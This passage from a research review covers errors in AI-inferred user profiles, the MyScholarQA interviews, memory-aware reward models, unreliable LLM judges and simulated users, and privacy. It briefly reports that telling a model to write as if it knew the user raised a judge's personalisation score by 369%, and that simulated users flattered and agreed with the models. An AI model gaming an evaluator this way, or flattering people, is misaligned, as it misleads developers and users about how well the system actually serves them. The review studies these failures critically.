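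An inference can agree with the cited papers and still be wrong about the person who picked them. The judge's preference for personalised actions is also weak evidence, because it mainly shows that the actions matched the profile. Neither measure can detect a profile the user would reject.

### What the researchers objected to

The 21 interviewees were computer science researchers who already used deep research tools. Each brought five papers and three questions to a paid 90-minute session and thought aloud while using the system. They were satisfied with 73% of the items they judged, which included profile inferences, proposed actions and the system's attempts to carry out those actions in reports.

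One of the researchers then went through all 1,044 judgments and sorted the complaints into twenty kinds of error. These are the nine most common. The percentages are shares of the complaints about each part of the system.

| Part | Error | Share of complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Terms or details that don't fit the user's field | 27.6% |
| | A general claim that is true of only some of the papers | 17.9% |
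| | A convention of the field presented as a personal trait | 12.8% |
| | A false contrast, such as "You are X, not Y" | 12.2% |
| Actions | Too narrow | 43.8% |
| | Strays from the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Too vague | 38.0% |
| | Wrong style or format | 25.3% |
| | Ignores part of an action | 22.8% |

The percentages imply 156 complaints about profiles, 89 about actions and 79 about reports, so each of the nine errors has between 18 and 43 examples.

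About 28 of the profile complaints are about generalising from a few papers. Another 11, or 7.1%, are about overstated expertise, as in "You are a deep expert in X", which falls just outside the nine. In both cases, the papers support a weaker claim than the one in the profile. A paper that Noor wishes she had written is good evidence that the topic interests her, but not that she is an expert in it. If her profile overstates her expertise, the system may leave out explanations that an expert would not need from her reports.

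The instructions for writing profiles may have caused some of the errors. Balepur and colleagues asked the model for inferences that set the user apart from most other researchers, and told it to point out the difference where it was not obvious. This probably encouraged false contrasts. They also told it to leave out conventions of the field, but the model presented such conventions as personal traits anyway.

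Balepur's team slightly overstate the problem when they write that their automatic measures could not detect any of the nine errors. The judge's ratings had already shown that personalised actions often conflicted with the question, which is close to straying from it, and that reports failed to carry out about one action in six. The automatic test was much weaker on profiles, where it had found almost nothing wrong. Some errors also depend on information only the user has. For example, 8.3% of profile complaints concerned inferences that were true of the papers but unimportant to the person.

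The 73% satisfaction rate is hard to interpret because the interviewees did not rate unpersonalised reports for comparison. FSPO's human study, by contrast, compared personalised responses with ordinary ones. In an earlier trial with five students, all preferred MyScholarQA's reports to ScholarQA's, but they liked personalised and generic actions about equally often, at around 60%.

The interviewees were also a small group from one profession, and they chose the papers used to infer their profiles. Five carefully selected papers are much cleaner evidence than months of conversations about work, family and other people's problems, so profiles inferred from ordinary chats could contain more errors. But researchers may be unusually strict about technical terms, which were the most common source of complaints about the profiles.

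### Correcting a profile takes time

Reviewing the profile took about 45 of the 90 minutes. Participants thought the effort worthwhile because they could reuse the result. In a survey before the interviews, fewer than half wanted a research tool to ask them follow-up questions, and most preferred to pick from a list of actions. One interviewee wanted the system to learn about them once and then act accordingly. Someone who wants help with a single email would probably be less patient.

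The study did not compare reports written from corrected and uncorrected profiles, so it is unclear how much the corrections improved the final text.

People's choices also don't always reflect what they want. One participant avoided complex actions until the system had shown that it "understood the basics". Doubts about whether the system could carry out an action accounted for 13.5% of complaints about actions. A system that learned from these rejections might wrongly infer that the users weren't interested in the actions.

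Showing where a report has been personalised can also mislead people. Participants found the coloured highlights useful for skimming, but when an action had no highlighted text, some assumed that the system had skipped it. Sometimes the system had carried out the action but failed to highlight the passage.

### The same errors in ordinary conversations

Overgeneralisation is also the main problem in profiles inferred from chats. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a language model extract lasting facts and preferences from real and synthetic conversations, then asked three annotators to check them. The annotators rejected or doubted an additional 22% of the inferences from real conversations. When GPT-5.4 sorted the doubtful cases, 54% were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that a user "is learning French". Another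 16% treated the content of a task as a fact about the user, such as taking a fictional cover letter for the user's own career history. Unlike many of the invented attributes in MirageBench, these claims had some basis in the conversation.

Many of the errors were easy to fix. Zhang's team trained a small classifier on the annotators' judgments and used it to send suspect inferences back to the language model for revision. In a trial of 250 inferences, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to more than 90%.

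A correct inference can still be irrelevant to the request. The annotators thought about 20% of the inferences they saw should affect the response to a given prompt, while language models selected 40% to 60%. Even when the models received only inferences that most annotators considered relevant, the annotators judged 55% of the personalised responses to be no better than generic ones. But the annotators didn't know the people in the conversations and might have misjudged what those people would like.

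*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) avoids this problem by having 87 people judge responses to their own past ChatGPT requests. For each request, the same model wrote one response with access to memories of the person and one without. The memories came from the person's ChatGPT account and from recent events they had entered themselves. Participants could prefer either response or call the two about the same.

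| Instruction to the model | Preferred with memory | Preferred without memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

People's preferences also depended on the model. Under the middle instruction, they preferred the response with memory more often for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, but preferred the one without memory about twice as often for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers had selected requests where memory made a large difference to the response, so the figures don't describe everyday use, where memory may often change very little. They do show that people can like a response less even when the information it uses about them is true.

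### Judges and simulated users that miss the problem

Few researchers would have noticed these problems, because few ask real users. Balepur and colleagues surveyed 31 papers on personalisation from ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, and found that only two had studied real users. Eighteen used LLM judges, and only ten of those checked whether the judges were reliable.

The team then tested whether language models acting as judges could have caught the errors that the interviews revealed. Four models received what a participant had seen, along with a definition of one kind of error and six examples, and had to predict whether the participant was satisfied. Participants had been satisfied with two thirds of the test items, so a judge that always answered "satisfied" would be right 67% of the time. No model did significantly better than that for any of the nine kinds of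 error.

But the test could not have detected a slightly useful judge. The rarest of the nine errors had only about 54 test items, so a judge would have needed an accuracy of more than 80% to pass. Balepur's team also suggest that a judge trained on real users' ratings might do better.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* supports this suggestion. On pairs of responses where a participant had a strong preference, GPT-5.2 predicted the choice with 58.1% accuracy, compared with 55.0% for always picking the response without memory. A simple model trained on other participants' choices reached 72.8%. When ten people repeated their judgments three days later, they confirmed their strong preferences 73.9% of the time, so the trained model may be close to the best accuracy possible. Much of its accuracy came from general features such as length and headings, since it still scored 67.0% without any features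 related to memory.

The untrained judges mostly erred by favouring the response with memory. GPT-5.2 chose it 67% of the time and a standard reward model 81%, compared with 45% for participants. Judges may reward the appearance of personalisation. In an experiment in *APM* (2026), a benchmark for personalised style, researchers told a model to write as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about them. This raised the judge's personalisation score by 369%. Giving the judge a description of the user reduced the effect but did not remove it. A developer who optimises for such scores could end up with a system that keeps mentioning personal details and suits people less.

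Simulated users have their own faults. When GPT-4o played the participants in the PRISM-X experiment, it picked their favourite models 32% of the time after holding its own conversations, which was even worse than after reading theirs. Kirk and colleagues also found that it ranked the model shown first as the best in 45% of trials and the model shown last in 7%, compared with 24% and 29% for real participants. The simulated users praised and agreed with the models much more than people did and avoided divisive subjects such as abortion.

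These errors can make a system look either better or worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated and real American users on tasks where an AI agent acts for the user. On tasks where agents had always failed with simulated users, they succeeded 31% of the time with real people. On tasks where they had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, they succeeded 39% of the time with real people. A developer therefore can't correct simulated results by subtracting a fixed amount.

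### Which inferences people accept

People can also object to an accurate profile. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) asked 18 regular ChatGPT users to upload their chat histories to a tool that inferred things they had not stated. A request for help with a sick note, for example, might suggest something about a person's health and their relationship with their manager. The tool sorted its inferences into six categories, including interests, relationships and goals. In each category, participants rated one inference that stood out to them and another that the tool had flagged as especially sensitive, for a total of 215 ratings.

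Participants were more curious than upset. They rated their comfort at 4.0 out of 5 on average and considered 77% of the inferences accurate, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Inferences that were both intrusive and surprising caused the most discomfort.

| Participant's view of the inference | Number | Average comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
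| Intrusive but unsurprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

Surprise mattered partly because it made people wonder how the system had reached its conclusion and what else it could work out. This is a reason to show the evidence behind each inference, as MyScholarQA does.

Participants were uncomfortable with 22 inferences that they considered wrong, including one that described a single request as a habit, and with 15 that they considered accurate, on subjects such as gender identity and unpublished research. They also commonly objected that the system didn't need to know something. Of the 166 inferences they rated as accurate, they considered 23 not useful for the system to know. One person who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no reason for it to remember anything about family.

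These objections call for different controls, and an edit button alone would not provide them all. Users need to be able to correct or delete a wrong inference, but they may want to keep an accurate, private one and limit who can use it. Participants rated their comfort at 3.75 when the AI company used an inference to improve their conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act for them. Several also wanted inferences from a single task to expire when the task ended.

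The participants were few, American and very familiar with AI, and all had agreed to let a research tool analyse their chats. People who refused would probably have been less comfortable. The inferences came from the researchers' own tool, so they may differ from what ChatGPT infers or stores.

Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study with more sensitive data, *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*. They gave 465 people an app that analysed their calendar, contacts, location and ten of their photos, then showed them five inferences. They had designed the system to look for sensitive information, such as medical conditions and political views. Participants rated 49% of the inferences as fully accurate and another 17% as somewhat accurate. About a quarter of the inferences concerned "the user or someone close to them"; for example, a calendar entry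 for an ultrasound suggested a pregnancy. Letting users edit their own profiles does not protect friends and relatives who appear in the data but never see the profiles.

How a system gets its information also affects whether people accept it. In a survey at the end of the PRISM-X experiment, participants rated the acceptability of methods that rely on people's stated preferences or ratings at an average of 74 out of 100. Methods that infer a profile from sources such as demographics, chat history or psychological traits averaged 53. Participants recognised that chat history was useful but felt that relying on it gave them less control. MyScholarQA falls between the two, since it infers a profile but uses only papers the user has picked and lets the user correct the result.

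Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* that outsiders can recover part of a stored profile from an assistant's personalised behaviour, so hiding the profile does not make it fully private.
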